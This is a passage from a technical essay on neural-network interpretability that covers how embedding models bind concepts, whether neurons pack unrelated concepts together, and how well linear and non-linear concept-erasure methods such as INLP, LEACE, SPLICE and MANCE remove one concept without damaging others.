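A purely additive code fails when a single vector has to represent several objects. If each object is the sum of a colour direction and a shape direction, and a scene is the sum of its objects, then a red cube beside a blue sphere and a blue cube beside a red sphere both give red + cube + blue + sphere.

An interaction term between color and shape distinguishes the two scenes. Let a be +1 for red and −1 for blue, let b be +1 for a cube and −1 for a sphere, and represent each object as (a, b, ab). The first scene, a red cube and a blue sphere, is then (1, 1, 1) + (−1, −1, 1) = (0, 0, 2), while the second, a blue cube and a red sphere, is (−1, 1, −1) + (1, −1, −1) = (0, 0, −2).

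The third entry makes it harder to recognise colours in new combinations. A widest-margin classifier trained on red cubes, red spheres and blue cubes would label a blue sphere as red. Halving the third entry, to give (a, b, ab/2), lets the classifier label the blue sphere correctly, and the two scenes still differ. The interaction share of this code is 11 per cent. A modest interaction can support binding without preventing the model from recognising each concept on its own.

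CLIP often fails to match an image to the caption with the right pairing of colours and shapes, although probes can recover the pairing from the image vector or the caption vector alone. In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) found that CLIP's vector for a scene is close to a sum of vectors for whole objects. Such sums explained 90 to 92 per cent of the variance for captions and 75 to 84 per cent for images. When they subtracted one object's vector and added another's, probes identified the intended objects in 94 to 99 per cent of cases.

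The difficulty lies in how CLIP forms the object vectors. A small network could not learn to predict an object's vector from its colour and shape, which suggests that CLIP does not use one simple rule for all combinations. If the image and text encoders each memorise their own vector for a red cube, there is no reason to expect their vectors to match for an object that neither encoder has seen.

Uselis and colleagues then trained transformers from scratch on artificial scenes. With enough combinations in the training data, these models did bind colours and shapes correctly in new objects, by multiplying concepts. Multiplication, like addition, is a rule that applies to new combinations, so a combined code need not be learned separately for each one.

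This pressure is weaker in language models because they keep a separate vector at every token position. In the grid that Dai and colleagues found, the model records which city belongs to which person by adding two coordinates at the city's token. The pressure returns when the model has to summarise several things at one position.

### Concepts that need more than one dimension

Some individual concepts are hard to split into independent parts. Engels and colleagues described a circle that represents the days of the week. Its two coordinates can't vary independently, since a day at the far right of the circle must be halfway up. This shape is useful for prediction because moving forward two days is the same rotation, two-sevenths of a turn, whether the starting day is Monday or Saturday. If the days lay in order on a line, moving past Sunday would require a jump back to the start.

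Later work has found more intricate shapes. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, each of the five processes occupies roughly two dimensions of its own, and the activations within them form a pattern that the theory predicts. Contexts that lead to similar predictions lie close together. So concepts can be separate even when the dimensions within each concept depend closely on each other.

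The number of dimensions also varies with the type of concept. In the vision models that Uselis and colleagues studied, ordered properties such as size needed at most four dimensions and often only two, while properties with unordered values needed more. By analogy, register might take fewer dimensions than domain, because formality comes in degrees, while domains such as law and cooking have no natural order.

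The boundary between two concepts isn't always clear. The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, an interview with the chief technology officer of the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a subspace for a walking wolf in a vision model. The activation moves within this subspace as the wolf moves, so the subspace seems to represent the wolf, its parts and its position together. Whether this counts as one concept with several dimensions or several entangled concepts depends on what a researcher wants to edit.

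According to Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, most interpretability methods can handle multidimensional features as long as the features still behave linearly. The same applies to factorial experiments, which can compare whole subspaces instead of single directions.

### Do networks pack unrelated concepts together?

Both arguments for separation assume that a model has room for orthogonal directions. According to the superposition account, networks lack that room, so some concepts overlap and interfere with each other. This interference causes errors mainly when both concepts are present, so it causes fewer errors between rare concepts than between common ones. If two concepts occur independently, both appear in 1 text in 10,000 when each appears in 1 per cent of texts, and in 1 text in 4 when each appears in half.

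Much of the early evidence that networks pack concepts together came from neurons, the individual units in an MLP, that respond to apparently unrelated things. In October 2026, Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who had helped to publish that evidence, disputed the standard reading of it. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that most apparent packing comes from poor architectures, weak tools and a form of generalisation.

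The most famous case of a neuron that seemed to combine unrelated concepts was one in the image model InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape common to both. The circuit originally presented as an example of superposition seemed to spread a car feature over unrelated dog neurons, as if storing it for later layers, but Cammarata reports that nothing in the network recovers it. He also found that almost no neurons in the model's last layer were interpretable in the original architecture, but 99 to 100 per cent were after standard improvements, with the same size and training data. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller networks covered broader categories, such as many kinds of car, rather than combining unrelated concepts.

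In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 90 per cent of these had one main function, 7 per cent had two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. He attributes much of the apparent mixing of concepts to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron comes to detect related things during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

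Other studies support parts of this picture. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already shown that neurons can describe a model's computation as sparsely as autoencoder features can. Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and found that switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations among its expert-layer neurons raised the model's loss by only 2.9 per cent. Short descriptions of neurons also predicted, with 95 per cent accuracy, whether a neuron would fire in a given passage or in random text. But the paper acknowledges that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

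A neuron that is active on unrelated subjects may still contribute only one concept at a time. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds "John" both when a prompt is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about who wrote one of the Gospels. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

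Critics accept much of the evidence but question its significance. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and does not change the big picture, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. A looser definition allows more neurons to pass. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects to comparing the 90 per cent with the 1.7 per cent of neurons that a 2023 project found interpretable, because the two figures do not measure the same thing. The 2023 project studied an older model, GPT-2 XL, for which Cammarata's new estimate is about 70 per cent, based on a sample of 500 neurons, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. The two estimates for GPT-2 XL still differ in their tools and criteria.

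The main limitation of this evidence on entanglement is that it concerns neurons, while most of the subspaces in earlier sections lie in the residual stream. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects compression in the residual stream, where the need for it is greater, but not in the neurons, because superposition everywhere would create too much interference. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* gives some support to her claim about neurons. It re-examines a toy network that seemed to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons, and finds that the advantage came from an unintended mixing of inputs in the training targets. Without the mixing, the advantage vanished.

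The sizes of real models also support Linsefors's distinction. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, and each writes along its own direction into a residual stream of 1,600 dimensions. Those directions could not all be orthogonal even if every neuron had a single clear meaning. However, their average squared cosine can be as low as about 0.0006, which is almost the same as for random directions. The overlap this forces between any two neurons can therefore be tiny, although interference could build up when many are active together.

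The rotated example of Shi and colleagues showed that mixed neurons are just as inconclusive about the residual stream. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* adds two other ways a neuron can respond to several concepts without superposition. The model may represent concepts non-linearly, or it may represent combinations of concepts without separate features for their parts.

### What this implies for shape, domain and register

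These predictions are again inferences. Shape, domain and register are correlated in real text, and the accounts disagree about when that correlation should matter.

Suppose again that half of the texts in a collection are legal and half are about cooking, and that 90 per cent of the legal texts and 30 per cent of the cooking texts are formal. At the start of a text, a model that has learned these frequencies should assign formal legal text a probability of 45 per cent. A factored code multiplies the separate probabilities, 50 per cent for law and 60 per cent for formality, and gives only 30 per cent, so it loses information. Once both properties are obvious, one combination has a probability near 1, and the factored code loses almost nothing.

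The correlation should also make domain and register appear to overlap near the start of a text. If the model detects the domain before the register is clear, it should assign formal language a probability of 90 per cent in a legal text and 30 per cent in a cooking text. Changing the domain then moves the activation along the register direction, even if the two directions are at right angles and the researcher has balanced the texts. This effect should fade by the end of a plainly casual text. Two researchers could therefore reach different conclusions about the same model if one recorded activations from the first sentence and the other from the last.

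Training should continue to favor storing interactions between concepts if some words are common in only one combination of them. Suppose "hereinafter" makes up 1 in 1,000 words of formal legal text but only 1 in 100,000 words of casual legal text and of formal and casual cooking text, while "the" is equally common in all four. Going from casual to formal then multiplies the odds of "hereinafter" over "the" by 100 in legal text but leaves them unchanged in cooking text. Apart from a final rescaling, the next-token scores are a linear function of the last activation, so purely additive activations could not produce this pattern. Interactions should therefore be strongest in late layers and for familiar combinations such as contracts and recipes. If the noise experiments are a guide, interactions should also appear later in training than the main effects.

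Cammarata's argument that larger models learn narrower neurons leads to a similar expectation. A neuron that fires only for contract clauses, which are formal, legal and in list form, would have one clear meaning. But if it has activation 1 for that combination and 0 for the other seven, all seven effects in the factorial analysis are the same size, and the four interactions account for 57 per cent of the total. A model could therefore have neurons that are easy to interpret and still have large interactions between shape, domain and register. If such narrow neurons dominated, the interaction share should grow with model size, but it shows no clear growth in the language models measured so far.

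The superposition account mainly concerns whether concepts share directions. Every text has a register, so if register shared directions with another common property, the overlap would cause frequent errors. Training should therefore give register its own directions. Particular domains, such as law and cooking, are rarer and seldom occur together, so they could share directions with each other or with other rare concepts without causing many errors.

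This prediction would change if a model were severely short of dimensions. In the collection above, domain and formality have a correlation of 0.61, so a single direction for "formal and legal" would keep 81 per cent of their combined variance if both varied equally. That direction would be more like the broad categories in Cammarata's smaller vision models than like a packing of unrelated concepts, and it would make it impossible to edit domain and formality separately within that subspace. Very small models should therefore show more overlap between law and formality than larger ones.

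The need to handle unseen combinations probably influences these three properties less than one might infer from the theorem, because training rewards a model only for predicting the texts in its training data. Casual legal advice is common enough online for errors on it to affect the training loss, but a recipe in the style of a contract is so rare that confusing it with law has almost no effect. A model may handle such a recipe well because it learned separate codes for other reasons, or it may handle it poorly.

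Binding should matter only when a text has parts with different properties. If a casual email quotes a formal contract, for example, a vector that stores both registers and both kinds of content as a sum doesn't record which register goes with which content. To recover the pairing at the end of the email, the model would need either an interaction between register and content or a way to attend to the separate parts.

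## Can one concept be removed without damaging the rest?

Erasure changes activations so that a specified class of probes can no longer detect a concept in them. A developer might want to erase a bias, such as judging job applicants by gender, or harmful knowledge. The problems that arise depend on how the concepts are entangled. If two concepts overlap, or are correlated in the data, erasing one tends to damage the other. If they interact, removing one concept's average effect can leave it detectable in every context.

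### From repeated projection to a single edit

The simplest approach is to find a concept's direction and set every activation's component along it to zero. Other directions may still carry some of the concept, so Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, repeated the step. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, projects out the direction it uses, and trains a new classifier on what remains. It stops when a new classifier does no better than always guessing the most common value. They suggested using INLP to make a model that judges formality ignore a text's topic, but they mainly tested it on gender in word vectors. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy at recognising gender-biased words had fallen from 100 to 49.3 per cent, but a small non-linear network still scored 85.0 per cent.

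Repeated projection can remove other concepts along with the target. In the earlier plane example, legal and cooking lists sit at (4, 3) and (2, −3), and legal and cooking stories at (−2, 1) and (−4, −1). The widest-margin classifier for shape uses the direction (3, −1). Projecting it out leaves one dimension, in which lists still average higher than stories, so INLP runs a second round and removes that dimension too, which erases domain as well as shape.

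The same thing happens on a larger scale in real models. *LEACE* (2023) reports that 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 of the 768 dimensions in the activations of the language model BERT without fully erasing part of speech. Removing that many dimensions would take away about 47 per cent of an unrelated direction's squared length on average. Many of those rounds may be unnecessary. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that one projection, along the difference between the class averages, hid gender from linear classifiers as effectively as INLP did. It also found that INLP's later rounds had much the same effect as random projections.

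LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) guarantees that, after its edit, no linear probe can predict the concept with a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. This applies to any convex loss, such as the cross-entropy used to train most probes. The guarantee holds if and only if the activations have the same average for every class, meaning every value of the concept. Because the probe is linear, its average prediction for a class equals its prediction for the class's average activation. With a convex loss, replacing the predictions for a class with their average can't increase the expected loss. If the class averages are equal, the probe can therefore do no better than one constant prediction.

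Among all edits that multiply activations by a matrix and add a constant vector, LEACE meets this condition with the smallest mean squared change. Its formula is

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average activation, W rescales the activations so that they vary equally and independently in all directions, P projects onto the directions that vary with the concept after rescaling, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that ordinary projection makes the same edit if the activations already average zero and their coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

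LEACE's smaller change does less damage to the model's predictions. Erasing part of speech from every layer of LLaMA 7B with LEACE raised the model's prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. An older method that ignores correlations between activation coordinates raised it to 3.24, while erasing random subspaces of the same size left it at 0.69. A researcher using only the older method would have overestimated how much the model relies on part of speech.

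### What overlap costs

Let ρ be the cosine between the directions of two concepts, A and B. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, show that projecting out B removes a fraction ρ² of A's squared length. In a small subspace, even unrelated concepts lose something. Erasing a concept with four values can require removing up to three dimensions. If all the concepts lie in the same ten-dimensional subspace, removing three dimensions takes away 30 per cent of an unrelated direction's squared length on average, compared with less than 0.1 per cent in 4,096 dimensions.

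As in the earlier example of motion and colour, a linear edit can avoid the loss by projecting at a slant instead of at right angles, unless the directions are identical or opposite. However, this stretches some vectors by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²), which can amplify noise. The factor is 1.25 when the squared cosine, ρ², is 0.36, and 10 when it is 0.99.

Samanta and colleagues tested a case where one concept cannot be removed without damaging another. Their small networks represent 16 features in four dimensions, with features A and B pointing in opposite directions. Erasing B with LEACE reduced its detection to chance but more than doubled the average squared error on A, from 0.020 to 0.044.

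*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) presents SPLICE, which uses a slanted projection to erase one concept exactly as thoroughly as LEACE does while keeping the activations' covariance with a chosen second concept. Doing both is impossible if the two concepts share a direction after rescaling. The table shows three ways of erasing shape from an activation (x, y) in the plane example, where the domain effect is originally (1, 2).

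| Edit | New activation | New domain effect | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the first entry | (0, y) | (0, 2) | 10 |
| LEACE | (0.4y, y) | (0.8, 2) | 9.2 |
| SPLICE, protecting domain | (0.5y, y) | (1, 2) | 9.25 |

All three results depend only on y, so they contain the same information. Holstege and colleagues prove that a linear classifier retrained without a penalty on large weights makes the same predictions after any two edits that erase the same directions. SPLICE can help when the part that uses the edited activations is fixed, as the remaining layers of a language model usually are.

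One experiment compared two erasure methods, LEACE and SPLICE, on the last layer of Llama models, using the odds of "he" over "she" after a profession. The aim was to erase stereotypes, such as the association of plumbers with men, and keep factual gender, as in "waiter" and "waitress". In Llama 3 8B, a one-unit increase in a profession's stereotype score multiplied the odds by 4.0 before erasure, and both methods brought this factor below 1. The factor for factual gender fell from 19.0 to 7.7 with LEACE but only to 13.4 with SPLICE. In Llama 2 7B, SPLICE instead raised it from 15.7 to 24.3. Preserving a concept's covariance, as SPLICE does, therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will use the concept as before.

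Image generators show a similar trade-off. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) derives a lower bound on the damage that erasing one concept does to others. The bound rises as the other concepts' activation regions overlap more with the erased concept's. The estimated overlap ranged from 0.27 for castles to 0.89 for dogs. Erasing dogs, cats or castles from the image model FLUX reduced a preservation score for neighbouring concepts to between 36 and 41, while the score for unrelated concepts stayed between 95 and 99.

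### What correlation costs

If two concepts are correlated, removing one can damage the other even when they have separate directions and their effects add. Suppose the first entry of an activation is 1 for law and 0 for cooking, and the second is 1 for formal language and 0 for casual language. Half the texts in the collection used earlier are legal, and 90 per cent of the legal texts and 30 per cent of the cooking texts are formal. So 75 per cent of the formal texts are legal, compared with 12.5 per cent of the casual ones.

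The average formal activation is (0.75, 1) and the average casual one is (0.125, 0). To hide register from linear probes, an edit has to remove the difference, (0.625, 1), which includes part of the domain direction. One number remains, the first entry minus 0.625 times the second:

| | Law | Cooking |
|---|---|---|
| Formal | 0.375 | −0.625 |
| Casual | 1 | 0 |

Formal and casual texts now have the same average, 0.125, but the edit has not really hidden register, because formal texts always score lower than casual ones within each domain. The edit has also damaged the domain information. Formal legal texts now score only 0.375 above casual cooking texts, compared with an original difference of 1 in the domain entry.

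He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that some conflict of this kind is unavoidable. If two two-valued concepts are correlated, no edit can hide one from linear probes both across the whole collection and within each value of the other, while keeping the other linearly readable. They also predict the damage. Let β be the difference between the two groups' shares, here 0.75 − 0.125 = 0.625, and let Δ be the original separation between the domains, in standard deviations. If the scores are normally distributed and equally spread, a formal legal text outscores a casual cooking text with probability

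Φ((1 − β)Δ/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For Δ = 2, this probability falls from 92 to 70 per cent. These pairs make up 63 per cent of all comparisons between a legal and a cooking text, so the overall figure falls from 92 to 79 per cent.

He and colleagues tested erasure on 19,237 chest X-rays. They aimed to detect a collapsed lung while hiding whether the patient had a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. About 88 per cent of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11 per cent of the rest. The table gives results for an image model trained on X-rays. Each figure is an AUROC, the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. TC-LEACE, their own variant, erases the directions that reveal the tube among patients with the same diagnosis.

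| Measurement | Before | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, non-linear probe | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Chest tube, all patients | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Chest tube, same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

After LEACE, the activations still revealed much about the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. Two other scores missed this. A linear probe for the tube scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit LEACE, and the score across all patients was 0.804, below the 0.886 that knowing only the diagnosis would give. Among patients with the same diagnosis, TC-LEACE hid the tube about as well as LEACE did, and it did much less damage to the linear diagnosis probe. It scores worse across all patients because it deliberately leaves in what the diagnosis itself reveals about the tube. On 85 pairs of facial attributes,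 most of them only weakly correlated, TC-LEACE had an advantage only on the strongly correlated pairs.

In the example of law and formality, removing a register direction estimated from a balanced factorial design would leave domain intact. On natural text, a probe could still predict register from domain, but that is unavoidable if domain remains readable.

Non-linear edits have a similar limit. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) shows that after perfect erasure of a concept A, at most H(X|A) bits of information about the original activation X can survive, where H(X|A) is the uncertainty about X that remains once A is known. The proof assumes a finite set of possible activations. In the example, knowing the register leaves 0.70 bits of uncertainty about the activation, so an edit that fully hides register can keep at most 0.70 bits. If the two concepts were uncorrelated,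 it could keep the full bit that identifies the domain. In the correlated collection, an edit that keeps a full bit must reveal at least 0.30 bits about register, the same amount that the domain reveals.

*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) gives conditions under which a concept can be erased perfectly without losing anything else. An encoder turns the activation into a code, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from the code and the concept's value. Training penalises any dependence between the code and the concept. If the code is fully independent of the concept and the decoder makes no errors, the code contains everything except the concept. The proof assumes that the concept is independent of all other content, and the paper acknowledges that otherwise no method can both fully erase the concept and fully preserve the rest. In the paper's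 simulations, weak dependence between the concept and other content caused only small losses.

### What interaction leaves behind

Interaction can defeat erasure even in perfectly balanced data. Dropping the first entry in the plane example leaves these values:

| | Law | Cooking |
|---|---|---|
| List | 3 | −3 |
| Story | 1 | −1 |

Lists and stories both average zero across the two domains, so a linear probe trained on both domains together can't distinguish them. Within law, however, anything above 2 is a list, and within cooking, anything below −2 is a list. A separate probe for each domain can therefore tell lists from stories perfectly. Similarly, after Houghton and colleagues removed the shared class direction, separate probes for each word could still tell nouns from verbs.

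A non-linear probe can identify lists without information about the domain, because lists are always further from zero. LEACE's guarantee also allows above-chance accuracy, since it covers convex losses and not the proportion of correct answers. For example, the rule "above 2 is a list" is right for three of the four cells without violating the guarantee.

The theory from He et al. also covers this case. LEACE removes at most one direction for a two-valued concept. If the concept's directions in two contexts are not parallel, LEACE therefore leaves a linear trace of the concept in at least one of them. In the example, shape changes the activation along (3, 1) in law and (3, −1) in cooking, which are not parallel.

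A concept can still be recovered from activations that are fully independent of it if another concept is known. Suppose an activation stores only the product of shape (list or story) and domain, each coded as +1 or −1, with all four combinations equally common. The product is +1 half the time for lists and half the time for stories, so you can't infer the shape from the product alone. But if you also know the domain, you can work out the shape.

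To hide shape in both domains of the plane example, an edit has to remove the directions (3, 1) and (3, −1). Together they span the plane, so the edit removes domain as well. With four shapes, four domains and three registers, erasing shape separately in every context could take 36 of the 47 possible dimensions, three for each of the 12 contexts. This could easily leave nothing of a ten-dimensional subspace. Far fewer dimensions have to be removed if shape has nearly the same directions in every context.

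### Edits that stay near natural activations

Linear edits leave information about the concept that non-linear probes can read, and stronger edits usually do more damage to the rest of the representation. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), a concept became steadily harder to recover as the method kept fewer dimensions.

Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, propose that the damage depends on where an edit moves the activation. They assume that natural activations lie near a possibly curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the whole space. They hypothesize that, of two edits with the same effect on the target concept, the one that stays on this surface preserves other concepts better. On the circle for days of the week, for example, such an edit would move along the circle instead of cutting across its empty middle.

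Their method edits each activation in small steps:

1. Train a small non-linear probe for the concept, and find the direction in which its reading changes fastest.
2. Find the nearest unedited activations from natural inputs, and run PCA on them to estimate the directions in which the surface extends.
3. Keep only the part of the probe's direction that lies along the surface, giving more weight to directions in which the neighbours vary more.
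4. Subtract a multiple of the activation's component along the resulting direction, but move the activation no further than a set fraction of its average distance to the neighbours.
5. Repeat, training a new probe every eight rounds.

The strongest version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and then removes the two directions in which the spread of activations differs most between the concept's values. This second step can detect interactions. In the plane example, the values left after dropping the first entry are 3 and −3 for lists but 1 and −1 for stories, so the spreads differ. Removing the remaining dimension would erase shape, but it would also erase domain.

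Avitan and colleagues tested 13 language models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. They erased sycophancy, gender or safety, and each time chose a second concept to preserve, such as profession when erasing gender. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate a new non-linear probe was after erasure than always guessing the most common value. Each average covers only those of the 39 settings in which accuracy on the preserved concept fell by no more than the stated limit.

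| Method | Loss of at most 1 point | Loss of at most 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.3 (38 settings) | 18.6 (39) |
| INLP | 14.1 (38) | 13.8 (39) |
| Obliviator, an earlier non-linear method | 4.3 (39) | 4.0 (39) |
| MANCE++ without the surface constraint | 5.7 (20) | 9.8 (30) |
| MANCE++ | 1.6 (33) | 0.0 (37) |

The largest gains were for gender, which is correlated with profession. MANCE++ reduced the gender probe to chance with a loss of at most five points in 12 of 13 models, while Obliviator did so in none. On 40 facial attributes in an image model, MANCE++ also stayed within the limits more often than Obliviator, especially when the preserved attributes were strongly correlated with the target.

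The size of its lead is uncertain. In another comparison in the same paper, Obliviator stayed within the one-point limit in only 13 settings. Avitan and colleagues also chose each method's best step using the same test results they report, which favours methods with many steps over LEACE, which has only one. The version without the surface constraint also lacks the individual limit on step size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of staying on the surface.

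These results also come from probes trained on all contexts together. Suppose MANCE++ made gender completely undetectable to such probes but left nurses distinguishable from everyone else. If gender and nursing are correlated, He and colleagues' proof implies that gender must still be detectable among nurses, among the others, or both. Avitan and colleagues also measured only the concepts they chose to preserve, so we don't know what happened to the rest.

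### Editing many facts at once

Overlap can also make edits fail more often when many of them share a structure. *Orthogonal Representation Editing* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested MEMIT, an established method for changing facts in a model's weights, on Llama-3-8B. MEMIT succeeded on 86 per cent of unrelated facts. When all the facts followed the pattern "The capital of [country] is [city]", it succeeded on 71 per cent in French, 64 per cent in Chinese and 56 per cent in a mixture of the two. Yu, Lu and colleagues attribute the drop to interference between edits with similar representations, although the facts about capitals may also have been harder to edit for other reasons.

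To address this, they remove shared structure from each edit before applying it. They collect activations for unrelated facts with similar sentence patterns and use PCA to find the main directions, which they call the general semantic subspace. The edit for a fact starts as Δ, the activation for the new statement minus the activation for the old one. The cleaned edit is Δ − UUᵀΔ, where the columns of U are these directions. They then train a small module to make the cleaned edits, with a gate that controls which tokens it acts on.

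The following results are for Llama-3-8B after 2,000 edits. "Edited" is the success rate on the original prompts, "reworded" is the success rate on paraphrases, and "unrelated" measures how well the model retained other facts.

| Benchmark and method | Edited | Reworded | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZsRE, MEMIT | 87.1 | 84.2 | 32.1 |
| ZsRE, AlphaEdit | 87.4 | 83.9 | 32.0 |
| ZsRE, orthogonal editing | 94.2 | 89.0 | 29.9 |
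| CounterFact, MEMIT | 94.6 | 69.6 | 88.3 |
| CounterFact, AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 92.9 | 67.3 |
| CounterFact, orthogonal editing | 98.7 | 92.2 | 83.1 |

AlphaEdit, another weight-editing method, is designed to protect existing knowledge. Orthogonal editing had a higher edit success rate than MEMIT on both benchmarks but preserved unrelated facts less well. In Qwen-2.5-7B, it also scored lower than MEMIT for unrelated facts on ZsRE (35.4 against 41.7), but slightly higher on CounterFact.

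The cleaning step keeps edits out of the chosen subspace, but two cleaned edits can still overlap outside it. PCA also misses whatever is the same in all the sample facts. The gated module may account for some of the gains too.

### Checking that a concept is gone

Before deleting a concept, a developer has to decide where it should be undetectable. If a hiring model should treat men and women in the same profession alike, the relevant test is whether gender can be detected among people in the same profession. Hiding applicants' gender altogether also removes some information about their profession, because the two are correlated.

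Counting how often the target occurs with each concept to be kept helps before an edit, because correlation predicts damage to those concepts. Comparing the target's direction across contexts also helps, because a direction that changes with context predicts that a single edit will leave the target readable. For linear readers, the loss can be estimated using only measurements from before the edit. On the facial attributes, He and colleagues' formula did this and explained 92 to 96 per cent of the variation in the main part of the loss.

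After the edit, a failed probe is false comfort in several situations:

- **The probe is old.** If an edit halves a coordinate, an existing probe may fail, but a new one can double its weight. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) shrank directions without deleting them, and new linear probes had an average accuracy of 0.893 both before and after.
- **The probe saw only the fitting data.** LEACE guarantees failure there. On new faces, linear probes scored an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.55 in He and colleagues' tests, and non-linear ones 0.86 to 0.90.
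- **The probe pools all contexts.** Separate probes for each domain or profession can find what interaction leaves behind. Adding the domain as an extra input to one linear probe isn't enough in the plane example, because the direction for shape has to reverse between domains.
- **The probe reads only the output.** Samanta and colleagues trained their networks to stop reporting a feature, which reduced its detection from the output to chance. Restoring a single bias, the constant added before the output, raised the AUROC from 0.50 to 0.82.

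Any classifier that uses the edited activations needs to be tested again if it is retrained. In the LEACE study, erasing gender from BERT's activations reduced the gap in how reliably a classifier recognised men's and women's professions from 0.198 to 0.084. Retraining the classifier on the edited activations raised the gap to 0.158, although its overall accuracy hardly changed.

Tests for damage should include the target's closest neighbours, since the image generators preserved unrelated concepts well even when they lost related ones. For language models, the edited activations must also be put back into the model, because later layers may recover the concept from other token positions, and generated text can reveal damage to concepts that nobody thought to probe. Conversely, a probe may still detect a concept that no longer affects the model's output, in which case a stronger edit would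 only add damage.
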